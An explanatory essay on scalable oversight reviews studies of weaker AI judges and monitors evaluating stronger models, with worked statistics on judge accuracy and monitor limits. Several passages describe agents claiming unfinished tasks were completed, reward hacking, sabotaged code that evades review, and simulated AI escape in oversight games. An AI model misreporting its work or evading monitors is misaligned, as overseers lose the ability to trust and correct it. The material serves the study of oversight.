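# Can a less capable overseer still be the better judge of behavior?

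## What does it take to judge a more capable system well?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as providing reliable labels, reward signals or critiques that stay effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. An overseer is any person, model or program that decides whether another system's behavior is acceptable. It is a judge when it rules on an answer and a monitor when it watches a system at work. The supervised system is called the agent, or the policy during training.

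Capability is how well a system does tasks itself. Researchers measure it by the share of problems the system solves or its scores on general benchmarks. Judging accuracy is how well an overseer separates acceptable from unacceptable behavior, whether or not the overseer could have done the task.

A patient choosing a treatment for a damaged knee is an overseer in this sense. The patient cannot operate and may not follow the surgeon's account of the ligament. But without any surgical skill, the patient can ask how many earlier patients walk without pain a year later, notice that the surgeon has not opened the latest scan, get a second opinion, and refuse the operation. These steps won't catch every mistake. For example, a patient has little chance of spotting the wrong implant size before the operation.

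The AI counterpart is a small model grading a larger one's solution. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models as judges of solutions to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The judges had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. The solutions came from two "student" models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and the larger student solved 95% of the problems in a standard set of school mathematics. The best judge, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, agreed with the answer key on 89.55% of solutions across both students. A judge with 4 billion parameters reached 87.81%, while the weakest, with 1 billion, reached only 65.53% even when allowed to reason at length.

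This is less surprising than it sounds, because every judge received a trusted correct answer, called a reference answer, and much of the work was checking whether two answers matched. Size is also a loose proxy for capability, since a newer small model can solve more than an older large one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, pairing a judge with a model only where the model has a higher unaided solve rate than the judge.

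### Doing, recognizing and acting

When people discuss oversight, they conflate three abilities under the word "capability": doing the task, recognizing a good result, and acting on that judgment. The patient can't do the task, can partly recognize a good result, and may or may not have the courage to act.

Even the most skilled people can fail to recognize good decisions. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go and probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognize as good. Its training didn't require anyone to recognize them, because the rules of Go determine who won and the program could train on that result. No comparable rules determine whether health advice is good, so the overseer's ability to recognize good advice matters a great deal.

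How well an overseer judges also depends on whose work it is judging. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports a test of an automatic grader on proofs from two small models. Human experts gave these proofs an average of under 1 point out of 7, and about 70% scored zero. The grader made much smaller errors on them than on proofs by the strongest models, because the subtle mistakes in a nearly complete proof are harder to catch than the flaws in a hopeless one. An overseer's accuracy on weak agents is therefore little evidence of how well it would judge strong ones.

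A judge must also act on what it recognizes, which is a separate ability that current AI judges can lack. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave judges claims with evidence attached and four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting, or not enough evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence generally refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged N-95 use by patients with lung disease. A panel of three judges returned "refuted" with a mean confidence of 0.96, although the dataset's label was "conflicting".

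Xu then asked individual judges, in a fresh conversation, whether the same evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 conflicting cases where it had earlier ruled for only one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. The models were not simply agreeing with the question, since they answered yes on only 7.5% and 11.6%, respectively, of the one-sided claims they had decided correctly.

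Xu raises the worry that asking a judge about conflict directs its attention to conflict it may never have noticed while ruling. A second test partly addresses this by having the judges list the evidence for and against before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra had itself listed opposing items in 18 of the 27 cases where it still ruled one way, and Claude Sonnet 5 had done so in 23 of 33. The fresh-conversation result holds only for these two models, since two others failed validity checks that Xu had fixed in advance.

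### Counting an overseer's errors

Suppose a judge marks 100 answers, 80 good and 20 bad. It gives each answer a probability of being good and accepts those above 50%.

| Stated chance that the answer is good | Verdict | Good answers | Bad answers | Share actually good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Accept | 57 | 3 | 95% |
| 70% | Accept | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| 30% | Reject | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 10% | Reject | 2 | 8 | 20% |
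| Total | | 80 | 20 | 80% |

A false acceptance occurs when a judge approves bad behavior, and a false alarm occurs when it rejects good behavior. Here the judge accepts 8 of the 20 bad answers, a false acceptance rate of 40%, and rejects 8 of the 80 good answers, a false alarm rate of 10%. The two errors have different causes in practice. *OSReward* (2026) sorts the mistakes of judges that assess agents operating computers. The false acceptances include runs where the agent stopped short of the goal but claimed to have completed it. The false alarms include runs where the agent reached the goal by a route the judge did not expect.

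This judge gets 84 of 100 verdicts right, but a judge that accepted everything would get 80 right, because 80 of the cases are good. Plain accuracy therefore barely separates the two. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of bad cases caught (12 of 20, or 60%) with the share of good cases approved (72 of 80, or 90%). This judge scores 75%, while accepting everything or rejecting everything would score 50%.

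A judge that flags too many runs can look good if only the faults it catches are counted. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) took correct runs by AI agents working in simulated health records and planted one clinical error in each of 416 copies. He then compared how often six AI judges flagged the faulty copies and the correct originals. When the judges saw only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs. If the planted error left the answer unchanged, they flagged the faulty copies no more often than the originals. Such a judge catches over half of those faults, but its balanced accuracy is about 50%, which is no better than chance.

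AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a judge ranks answers, regardless of the cutoff. It is the probability that a random good answer scores above a random bad one, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. The table contains 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs. The good answer scores higher in 1,197 of them and ties in 286, so the AUC is (1,197 + 143) / 1,600, or about 0.84.

Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often it is right. This judge is close in its top two rows but far off in the third, where it gives answers a 30% chance of being good and 60% of them are. The gaps in the four rows are 5, 5, 30 and 10 points, an average of 12.5. AUC does not detect this fault because it depends only on how the judge ranks the answers. Halving every stated probability would make the calibration much worse but leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged.

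Moving the cutoff changes the judge's errors but not its ranking of the answers. If the judge accepts only answers in the 90% row, it catches 17 of the 20 bad answers instead of 12, but it also rejects 23 good ones instead of 8. The 15 extra false alarms result from conservatism, a readiness to reject, defer or fall back on a safe default when unsure.

### See, recognize, report

Catching a fault takes three steps. The evidence of the fault has to be visible to the overseer, the overseer has to recognize it, and then it has to report it:

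P(caught) = P(visible) × P(recognized, if visible) × P(reported, if recognized)

Each later probability in the formula covers only the cases that passed the step before, so the steps can be related. If any probability is zero, the whole product is zero. One of Ghafouri's planted errors is a skipped laboratory check that leaves the agent's final answer unchanged. A judge that sees only the final answer therefore can't tell the faulty run from the correct one, however much medicine it knows.

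It is hard to measure whether a judge recognizes an error, because it can object to a bad answer for a bad reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests judges on answers that cite a document since replaced by another, and credits a catch only when the judge names the replaced document and gives its replacement as the reason. A complaint of a "content error" does not count, because the judge has noticed a problem without identifying it.

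The last two factors are much older than AI oversight. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of a financial audit as the "market-assessed joint probability" that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. This joint probability is the chance of discovery times the chance of a report given discovery. "Market-assessed" means that the probability is outsiders' estimate, which may differ from the truth. DeAngelo's definition remains one of the two most cited in the field, according to Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng in *Measuring Audit Quality*.

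Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, describe and criticize DeAngelo's economic account of whether auditors report the breaches they find. In that account, auditors bid low to win a client and recover the loss through later fees. The client can threaten to take those fees away, which pressures the auditor to keep quiet. But an auditor who hides one client's breach risks losing all its other clients if the story comes out, so a large firm has more to lose by cheating. Simunic and Stein object that nobody had demonstrated the learning curve on which the argument rests. They also find the link between what an auditor stands to lose and the chance of *discovering* a breach very vague. The second objection applies to any overseer, because a strong incentive to report problems does not by itself improve the ability to recognize them.

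Accountants use "independence" to mean an auditor's resistance to client pressure. For AI overseers, "incorruptibility" is a clearer word. It covers resistance to persuasion, favoritism, collusion and training pressure, any of which can change a verdict even when the facts stay the same. "Independence" can then keep its statistical meaning, which is how unrelated the overseer's errors are to the agent's. For example, an honest second opinion adds little if the second doctor has the same training and blind spots as the first.

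A less capable overseer can catch more faults than a stronger one if it reports a larger share of those it recognizes. Suppose both see the same evidence. The stronger overseer recognizes 90% of visible faults and reports 60% of those, so it catches 0.90 × 0.60 = 54%. The weaker one recognizes 65% and reports 95% of those, so it catches about 62%. It would lose this lead if it could see the evidence for only 80% of the faults while the stronger overseer saw all of it, because it would then catch about 49%.

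The example leaves out false alarms. Suppose the stronger overseer rejects 5% of good behavior and the weaker one, which is quicker to report, rejects 20%. Their balanced accuracies are then about 75% and 71%, so the stronger overseer now scores higher. The example also treats the 65% as fixed. An agent that adapts to the weaker overseer will shift its faults toward the 35% that the overseer misses, and this can happen without any intent if training rewards whatever behavior the overseer accepts.

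### Sandwiching

To study this, researchers need to know when the overseer is wrong, which is hard if the agent is more capable than everyone available. Cotra's 2021 proposal, known as sandwiching, was to pick a task where a model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model without help from the more capable group, the experts, who then judge how well the first group did. Cotra's running example was health advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had been trained on far more medical text than the average forum user has read but had no particular tendency to give its best advice.

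Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions with the help of a chat model that was often wrong. Alone, participants averaged 57% correct, and the model at its best scored 66%. Together they reached 75%, compared with an estimated 90% for experts. A second task, answering questions about long stories in under five minutes, produced a similar pattern. On the exam questions, the model's help raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80%, and their calibration error rose from 6 points to 12.

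A later reanalysis weakens the case that the gain came from oversight. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that participants who answered exam questions correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and that accuracy was highest when they had exchanged none. They suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, a strategy that raises the score but involves little judging. On the story task, they found no relationship between the number of messages and accuracy.

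Researchers have also used sandwiching tests to study more elaborate methods such as debate, in which a judge hears a proposer and an opposing critic. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side.

### Three jobs for an overseer

Judging a single answer is the simplest job. The answer is finished, the judge can take its time, and a mistake costs one mistake.

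Judging is harder when the verdicts serve as a training reward, because the policy changes in response to them. Ghafouri cites Doctor-R1, a clinical agent trained on an AI judge's scores for each turn of the conversation, including its safety. Random errors in such scores partly cancel out over many examples, but a consistent error teaches the policy to exploit it. This leads to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the behavior it should measure does not improve.

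A monitor watching an agent at work has to follow a long run of actions, often quickly enough to stop a bad one. Something can go wrong midway and leave no trace in the final screens or the agent's closing account, which *OSReward* lists as a separate category of failure. Bad actions may also be rare, and then false alarms can far outnumber real catches. If the judge from the table reviewed 10,000 actions, 10 of them bad, at the same rates it would catch 6 and raise 999 false alarms, so someone would have to read about 168 alerts for each bad action it caught.

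## Must a judge be able to do the task itself?

Someone who can't answer an exam question seems a poor choice to grade it, at least without an answer key. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds for language models. They used 40 questions from the mathematics and reasoning parts of an existing benchmark and 160 new ones about business and finance. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 answers. The researchers dropped the 13% of answers on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

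Five of the models then served as judges. In one test, the judge marked a single answer as right or wrong. In the other, it saw a right answer and a wrong one and had to pick the right one. The judge was given no reference answer, its own answer as the reference, or a reference written by a human expert. Since every judge had also answered the questions, the researchers could compare how it graded questions it had got right with how it graded those it had got wrong.

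They measured agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = 1 − (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases on which the graders agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If chance alone gives 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.78 means the graders agree on 89% of cases, and a kappa of 0.14 means they agree on 57%.

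Those are GPT-4o's two scores when it picked between answers with its own answer as the reference. It reached 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.14 on the rest. The other judges' scores fell in the same way:

| Judge | Own reference, question answered correctly | Own reference, question answered wrongly | Human reference, question answered correctly | Human reference, question answered wrongly |
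|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Phi-4 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

With human reference answers, GPT-4o scored 0.80 on the same questions where it scored 0.14 with its own, so it could compare the answers well enough once it knew the right one. This suggests the drop didn't occur just because some questions are harder for anyone to grade, regardless of the judge's own ability.

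A judge's overall score can hide this weakness. With its own references, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.64 across all the pairs, which looks respectable because it had answered most of the questions correctly. The hardest questions are also where people most need help telling good answers from bad.

A good answer key can outweigh a large difference in capability. When marking single answers, Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while the much stronger GPT-4o reached 0.52 with references it wrote itself. The weaker judge's advantage depended on the format, since with the same references Qwen scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.64 when picking between two answers. Capability still helped when both judges had the human references, with GPT-4o scoring 0.68 on single answers and 0.85 on pairs. All five judges date from 2024, and newer ones would fail on fewer of these questions.

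The reference answer given to a judge has to be correct, but who wrote it matters less. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, agreement was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had checked, which was not a statistically significant difference. With deliberately wrong references, agreement fell to 0.21, well below the 0.46 that judges reached with no reference. Wrong references also occur in practice. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references that came with the existing benchmark were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 and described the triangle as nonexistent.

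### Why a weaker judge saves so few expert labels

An unreliable judge can still be useful if someone corrects for its mistakes. Suppose a company wants to know what share of a new model's answers are right. Experts can check a few hundred answers at great expense, and an AI judge can mark any number of them cheaply. A debiasing method takes the judge's average mark over the large set and adds the average difference between the experts' marks and the judge's on the small set. If the judge accepts 80% of the large set, and the experts accept 10 percentage points more than the judge does on the small set, the estimate is 90%.

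This removes the judge's bias but leaves sampling error, which shrinks only as the experts check more answers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how many expert labels a judge can save in this way. Let *s* be 1 if an answer is truly right and 0 if it is wrong, let *s̃* be the judge's mark on the same scale, and let ρ be the correlation between the two. They proved that even with unlimited judge marks, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can cut the number of expert labels by more than this factor:

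1 / (1 − ρ²)

They then proved that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge's marks are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. The factor is then at most 2, so the company still needs at least half the expert labels it would need without the judge.

To see why, take a model that gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and a judge whose marks are correct 90% of the time. The model makes 100 mistakes and so does the judge. Estimating how often the judge is wrong is then about as hard as estimating how often the model is wrong, which was the original problem. How much the judge helps depends on which kind of mistake it makes:

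| Right answers per 1,000 | Judge's false acceptances | Judge's false alarms | ρ² | Labels needed to match 1,000 expert labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 (accepts everything) | 0 | none | 1,000 |
| 900 | 50 | 50 | 0.20 | 802 |
| 900 | 0 | 100 | 0.44 | 556 |
| 600 | 50 | 50 | 0.63 | 373 |

In the second row, the variance of *s* is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The simple correction replaces this with the variance of the difference between the expert's mark and the judge's, which is 0.10, so using the judge this way would make the estimate slightly worse. The best method gives the judge's marks a weight of only 0.44, which is the covariance of the two marks divided by the variance of the judge's marks (0.04 / 0.09). The variance then falls to 0.072, so 802 labels give as precise an estimate as 1,000 would without the judge.

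The third row shows the best a judge with this accuracy can do. The judge catches every wrong answer, but half of its rejections are mistakes. The factor can approach 2 but never pass it. If the model and the judge were both 99% accurate and the judge erred in the same way, the factor would be 1.98. In the last row, the judge is equally accurate but the model is weaker, and the judge now saves more than 60% of the labels.

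In practice, the savings were usually smaller than the limit allows. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on a benchmark of chat responses that experts had compared. The savings factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no marks helped, but the factor stayed below 2 when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

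A weaker judge can also rank models in the wrong order if nobody corrects its marks. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and uses its own answers as the key. One model gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and another gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. Each model loses a mark for every question it gets right and the judge gets wrong, so the first scores 95 and the second, better model scores 85.

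The theorem applies only to estimates of a model's average score, not to whether any single verdict is right, and it assumes that experts check a random sample of answers. It also compares the judge's accuracy at *judging* with the model's accuracy at the *task*. On yes-or-no questions these are the same skill, because marking an answer means deciding what the answer is. Dorner and colleagues note an exception where checking is much easier than doing. There, a judge could solve fewer problems than the model and still mark the model's answers more accurately than the model solves the problems. In a more general version of the theorem, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of expert checks needed by up to a factor of 4.

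### General ability and skill at oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat skill at oversight as something separate from general ability. They model oversight as a game that either the overseer or the agent wins, and give each a rating on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The difference between the ratings determines the overseer's chance of winning:

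P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_agent − E_overseer) / 400))

These are *domain* ratings, which measure skill at one particular game. Each model also has a *general* rating, for which the researchers used Chatbot Arena, a public ranking built from people's preferences between models' answers. In their model, domain skill depends on general ability in three stages:

- Below some level g₁, the player cannot play the game at all, and its domain rating stays flat. A toddler loses every game of chess, and a slightly cleverer toddler does too.
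- Between g₁ and g₂, the domain rating rises in a straight line, by α points for each point of general ability.
- Above g₂, the player has nothing left to learn and the rating is flat again, as with perfect players of tic-tac-toe, who always draw.

Engels and colleagues tested for this three-stage pattern in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. Models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings followed the pattern, with some deviations among the weaker models.

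The overseer and the agent have separate lines because catching misbehavior and getting away with it are different skills. Suppose an overseer has a general rating of 1,000 and an agent has 1,200, but their lines give the overseer a domain rating of 1,100 and the agent 900. The less capable overseer is then 200 points ahead in domain rating, and its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 76%.

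The slopes determine how long the lead lasts. If the agent gains half a domain point for every general point, a successor with a general rating of 1,600 reaches a domain rating of 1,100 and wins half the time. An overseer therefore benefits when the game favors it at the start (a high intercept) and when extra ability helps the agent little (a shallow slope).

The researchers fitted such lines to four games: a social game of hidden roles, a debate before a judge, a search for malicious changes to code, and a simulated escape by an AI system. More capable overseers played better in all four, though only slightly better in the code game. More capable agents did little better in the debate and the escape game. In the code game their ratings were much higher, but mainly because they produced more sabotaged programs that worked. Among the programs that worked, sabotage by stronger models was no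 harder to spot.

Engels and colleagues then estimated the chance of overseeing an agent whose general rating is 400 points higher, a gap at which the stronger model would win about 91% of direct comparisons:

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Malicious code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is barely better than a judge would get by flipping a coin, since one of the two sides is right. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins.

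These figures are projections from the fitted lines, and they assume that neither player reaches a plateau. They also assume a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The researchers chose the number of steps that gave the best result for each game. Every step has to succeed, and the researchers treated the steps as independent, so three steps with a 90% chance each would all succeed 73% of the time. The researchers prompted the agents to misbehave, and real agents might be better or worse at it.

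The low figures show how quickly a lack of general ability can hurt an overseer, but they come from games in which the agent is trying to win. A judge checking an honest attempt at a problem has an easier job.

### A poor solver that checks well

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) had small models judge stronger models' solutions to problems. The small judge read the problem and the stronger model's full written reasoning, then answered yes or no to whether the reasoning was entirely correct. The problems came from MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and the logic puzzles of the LSAT (the American law school admission test).

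The faulty solutions were of two kinds. For planted errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted one mistake into a correct solution and carried it through to a wrong final answer. Natural errors came from problems on which most of the stronger models had failed. The table shows how often each judge solved the problems alone, followed by its balanced accuracy on each kind of error, where 0.5 is chance:

| Judge | MATH: solved alone | MATH: planted | MATH: natural | GPQA: solved alone | GPQA: planted | GPQA: natural |
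|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 21.4% | 0.865 | 0.793 | 27.0% | 0.569 | 0.542 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21.4% | 0.852 | 0.704 | 33.0% | 0.544 | 0.512 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.5% | 0.400 | 0.501 | 25.3% | 0.522 | 0.520 |

Phi-3-Mini solved 21.4% of the MATH problems but was a good judge of other models' solutions to them, with a balanced accuracy of 0.865. If it had judged perfectly on the problems it could solve and guessed on the rest, its balanced accuracy would have been about 0.61 (0.214 × 1 + 0.786 × 0.5). It would have had to solve 73% of the problems to reach 0.865 this way.

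Its true solve rate may well be higher than 21%. The planted errors were in problems that stronger models had solved, and those are probably easier than average. Three models of very different sizes also solved nearly the same share of MATH, which is odd. In a follow-up on a subset of the problems, a 14-billion-parameter model beat the average of the two smallest by only 4.9 points. These results suggest that something about the test, such as the format or permitted length of answers, held the scores down. The size of the gap between solving and checking is therefore uncertain, but closing it would take a very large correction, from 21% to 73%.

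Llama-3.2-1B shows that checking needs some ability too. It solved almost as many MATH problems as Phi-3-Mini but judged planted errors worse than chance, which means it objected to correct solutions more often than to faulty ones. It did no better than chance on natural errors. On the logic puzzles it did slightly better, scoring 0.559 on planted errors and 0.580 on natural ones, compared with 0.646 and 0.830 for Phi-3-Mini. One way to describe this is the plateau in Engels and colleagues' model, where a judge below some minimum ability can't play the oversight game at all.

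On GPQA, all three judges were close to chance. A judge can check algebra one line at a time, because each line should follow from the one before. A step in a chemistry argument may instead depend on a factual claim, such as how a particular compound reacts, that can't be checked against the rest of the argument. A judge without that knowledge lacks evidence as well as skill.

How easily a judge can check a solution also depends on how the agent writes it. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 problem solvers in the study, averaging 81% across the three sets, but Phi-3-Mini caught only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's natural errors on MATH. It caught 85% of the natural errors on MATH by QwQ-32B, which averaged 51% across the sets and wrote much longer solutions. Roytburg and colleagues also measured how well small models could finish a problem from only the first part of a solver's reasoning.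 On MATH, Phi-3-Mini more accurately judged the solutions of solvers whose partial reasoning helped the small models more. This correlation across about a dozen models fits the idea that compressed solutions leave out steps a weak judge needs, but it does not prove that training a model to write more helpfully would make its solutions easier to check.

This helps reconcile the study with the results of Krumdick and colleagues, whose judges did badly on questions they couldn't answer. When the reasoning is long and explicit, a judge can look for a bad step instead of working out the answer itself. The difference in material matters too, since many of the finance questions, like those in GPQA, required specialist knowledge.

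### When is checking easier than solving?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) argued that evaluating work is easier than producing it in most domains. Leike was then working at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The plan was for AI systems to do much of this research while people evaluated the results, which saves effort only if evaluating the research is easier than doing it.

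People can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. A shopper can compare two phones without being able to build one, and spectators can usually tell which team is winning. Wei adds in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a Sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check, and that a large website takes years to build, though anyone can quickly see whether it works.

Leike's most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees choosing at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.39. The committees could also have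 agreed on wrong decisions.

The formal version of the argument comes from computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, objected to generalizing from NP, because its problems are selected for being easy to check.

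Wentworth's counterexample is a task that can be harder to check than to do, which is writing a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone can write a program that prints a word and ends, but no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops.

Whether judging an answer is easier than producing it can depend on whether the author supplies a proof. Multiplying the primes 83 and 97 gives 8,051. To confirm that 8,051 is the product of two primes, someone who sees only that number has to search for the factors, which becomes very hard for numbers with hundreds of digits. If the author also supplies 83 and 97, the judge only has to multiply them and check that both are prime. The written reasoning in the MATH test helps a judge in a similar way, and a formal proof that a computer can check is the extreme case.

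This suggests a reply to Wentworth's counterexample. An overseer can reject any program it can't follow and ask for a simpler one, or for a proof, so it doesn't have to judge every possible program. The drawback is that this policy rejects good work that is complicated. It also fails if a bad program looks simple and safe, and an author who wants to deceive the overseer will try to write such a program.

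It is also much easier to check a claim that a program contains a fault than a claim that it contains none. Someone can point to a faulty line, but to confirm that there are no faults, the overseer has to rule them out on every line and for every input. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike proposes having a second model point out possible bugs, so that a person only has to confirm them. This helps with the bugs the model reports, but if it reports none, the person still has to decide whether the code is clean, or whether the model missed a bug or found one and didn't report it.

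The disagreement is narrower than the titles of the two posts suggest, because Leike lists exceptions too. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't detect a missing ingredient without laboratory equipment, so the market is full of poor products. Leike also warns that work designed to fool the evaluator may be much harder to evaluate than honest work.

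People still disagree about how much of the work they want to delegate to AI systems falls under these exceptions. A commenter on Leike's earlier post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, argued that alignment research falls under them. Choosing the proposals that look best to a human reviewer also favors those that fool the reviewer, which makes the review less reliable.

Leike answers that such doubts would apply to human researchers too. If evaluating alignment research were no easier than doing it, a person who found a solution could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find it again. This is a fair point about research in general, but the comparison is imperfect. People write relatively few proposals and have limited skill at fooling their colleagues, whereas an AI system could produce thousands and be rewarded in training for the ones reviewers like.

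Leike leaves open how much easier evaluating work is than doing it when the overseer has no feedback from the real world. An overseer normally learns a lot about a program by running it, but running code that might contain an attack could be dangerous. If the overseer can only read the code, Leike writes, it might be easier to rewrite it from scratch than to find a hidden flaw. In that case, the overseer would need to be able to do the task itself.

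## When do evidence and instructions matter more than capability?

Even an overseer that could do the task perfectly can't judge an AI's behavior if good and bad behavior look the same in the record it sees. Suppose a company's chatbot serves many customers, and one asks which delivery address is on their account. If the chatbot mixes up two customers and gives the wrong address, a monitor that reads only the conversation can't tell, however capable it is, because the reply looks just like a correct one.

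Most records reveal bad behavior to some degree. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) calculates the highest balanced accuracy that any monitor can reach with a given record. The calculation uses total variation distance (TV), the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Here, one distribution covers the records that good behavior leaves, and the other covers those that bad behavior leaves. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

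For example, suppose an agent should copy a database before changing it, and the monitor sees only the agent's closing message:

| Closing message | Careful runs | Careless runs |
|---|---|---|
| "Snapshot kept" | 60% | 20% |
| "Checkpoint kept" | 30% | 40% |
| "Finished" | 10% | 40% |

If the monitor approves only the message "Snapshot kept", it approves 60% of careful runs and 20% of careless ones, a gap of 40 points. No other choice of messages gives a larger gap, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.4.

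Balanced accuracy averages the shares of good cases approved and bad cases caught, and the monitor catches every bad case it does not approve, so:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [P(approve, if good) + 1 − P(approve, if bad)]

= ½ + ½ × [P(approve, if good) − P(approve, if bad)]

TV is the largest value that the last bracket can take, which gives the bound:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

In the example, the bound is 70%. A monitor that approves only "Snapshot kept" reaches it by approving 60% of careful runs and catching 80% of careless ones. In general, the best rule is to approve every record that is more likely to come from good behavior than from bad. Randomizing doesn't help, because a monitor that sometimes flips a coin only averages several rules, none of which can exceed the bound.

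The inequality is a standard result in statistics and has no term for capability, so it holds for a small model and for any future system, as long as both see the same record. But a capable overseer might know that the server keeps a log of every copy and ask to see that log, which would add to the record and raise the bound.

### Why monitors fall below the bound

An overseer can also do worse than its evidence allows. Xu splits the distance from a perfect score into three parts. The split uses a second quantity, written here as TVₖ, which is the largest gap the overseer could achieve with a rule based on what it knows.

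Suppose the overseer in the example doesn't know the difference between a snapshot, which is a full copy, and a checkpoint, which is only a marker. It has to treat the first two messages alike. Its best rule approves both, which covers 90% of careful runs and 60% of careless ones, so TVₖ is 0.3 and its own ceiling is 65%. If it actually scores 55%, it is 45 points short of perfect:

| Part of the shortfall | Formula | In the example |
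|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | ½ − ½ TV | 30 points |
| Missing knowledge | ½ (TV − TVₖ) | 5 points |
| Failure to use what it has | ½ + ½ TVₖ − balanced accuracy | 10 points |

Only more evidence can recover the 30 points. Explaining what a checkpoint is could make the next 5 available, and clearer instructions might recover the last 10. A more capable overseer might already know about checkpoints or need fewer instructions, so capability can still reduce the last two losses.

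### Telling a monitor what to check

To measure these parts, Xu built a test in which the true TV is known. A user asks for one of 40 kinds of personal detail, and the assistant states a value. The value belongs to the user in clean cases and to another customer in leaks. Each kind of detail has four equally plausible values, and a coin flip decides which value belongs to whom, so the two cases look identical and TV is 0.

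The coin flip fixed a flaw in an earlier version, whose value pairs were written by hand. Two leading AI models had certified that nobody could spot those leaks from a single conversation. A simple count then showed that the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. A monitor could exploit that pattern without understanding anything.

Xu then made some leaks visible by taking the leaked value from the wrong category, as in "your delivery address is O+". When every leak is of this kind, TV is 1 and a perfect score is possible. A 20-line program that checks whether the value belongs to the right category scored 100%. Nine language models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. When TV was 0, the models scored about 50%, which is the best any monitor could do.

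Xu found no evidence that more capable models did better. The rank correlation between capability and the size of the shortfall was 0.15 (p = 0.71). Several of the stronger models were among the worst because they gave nearly the same verdict whatever they were shown.

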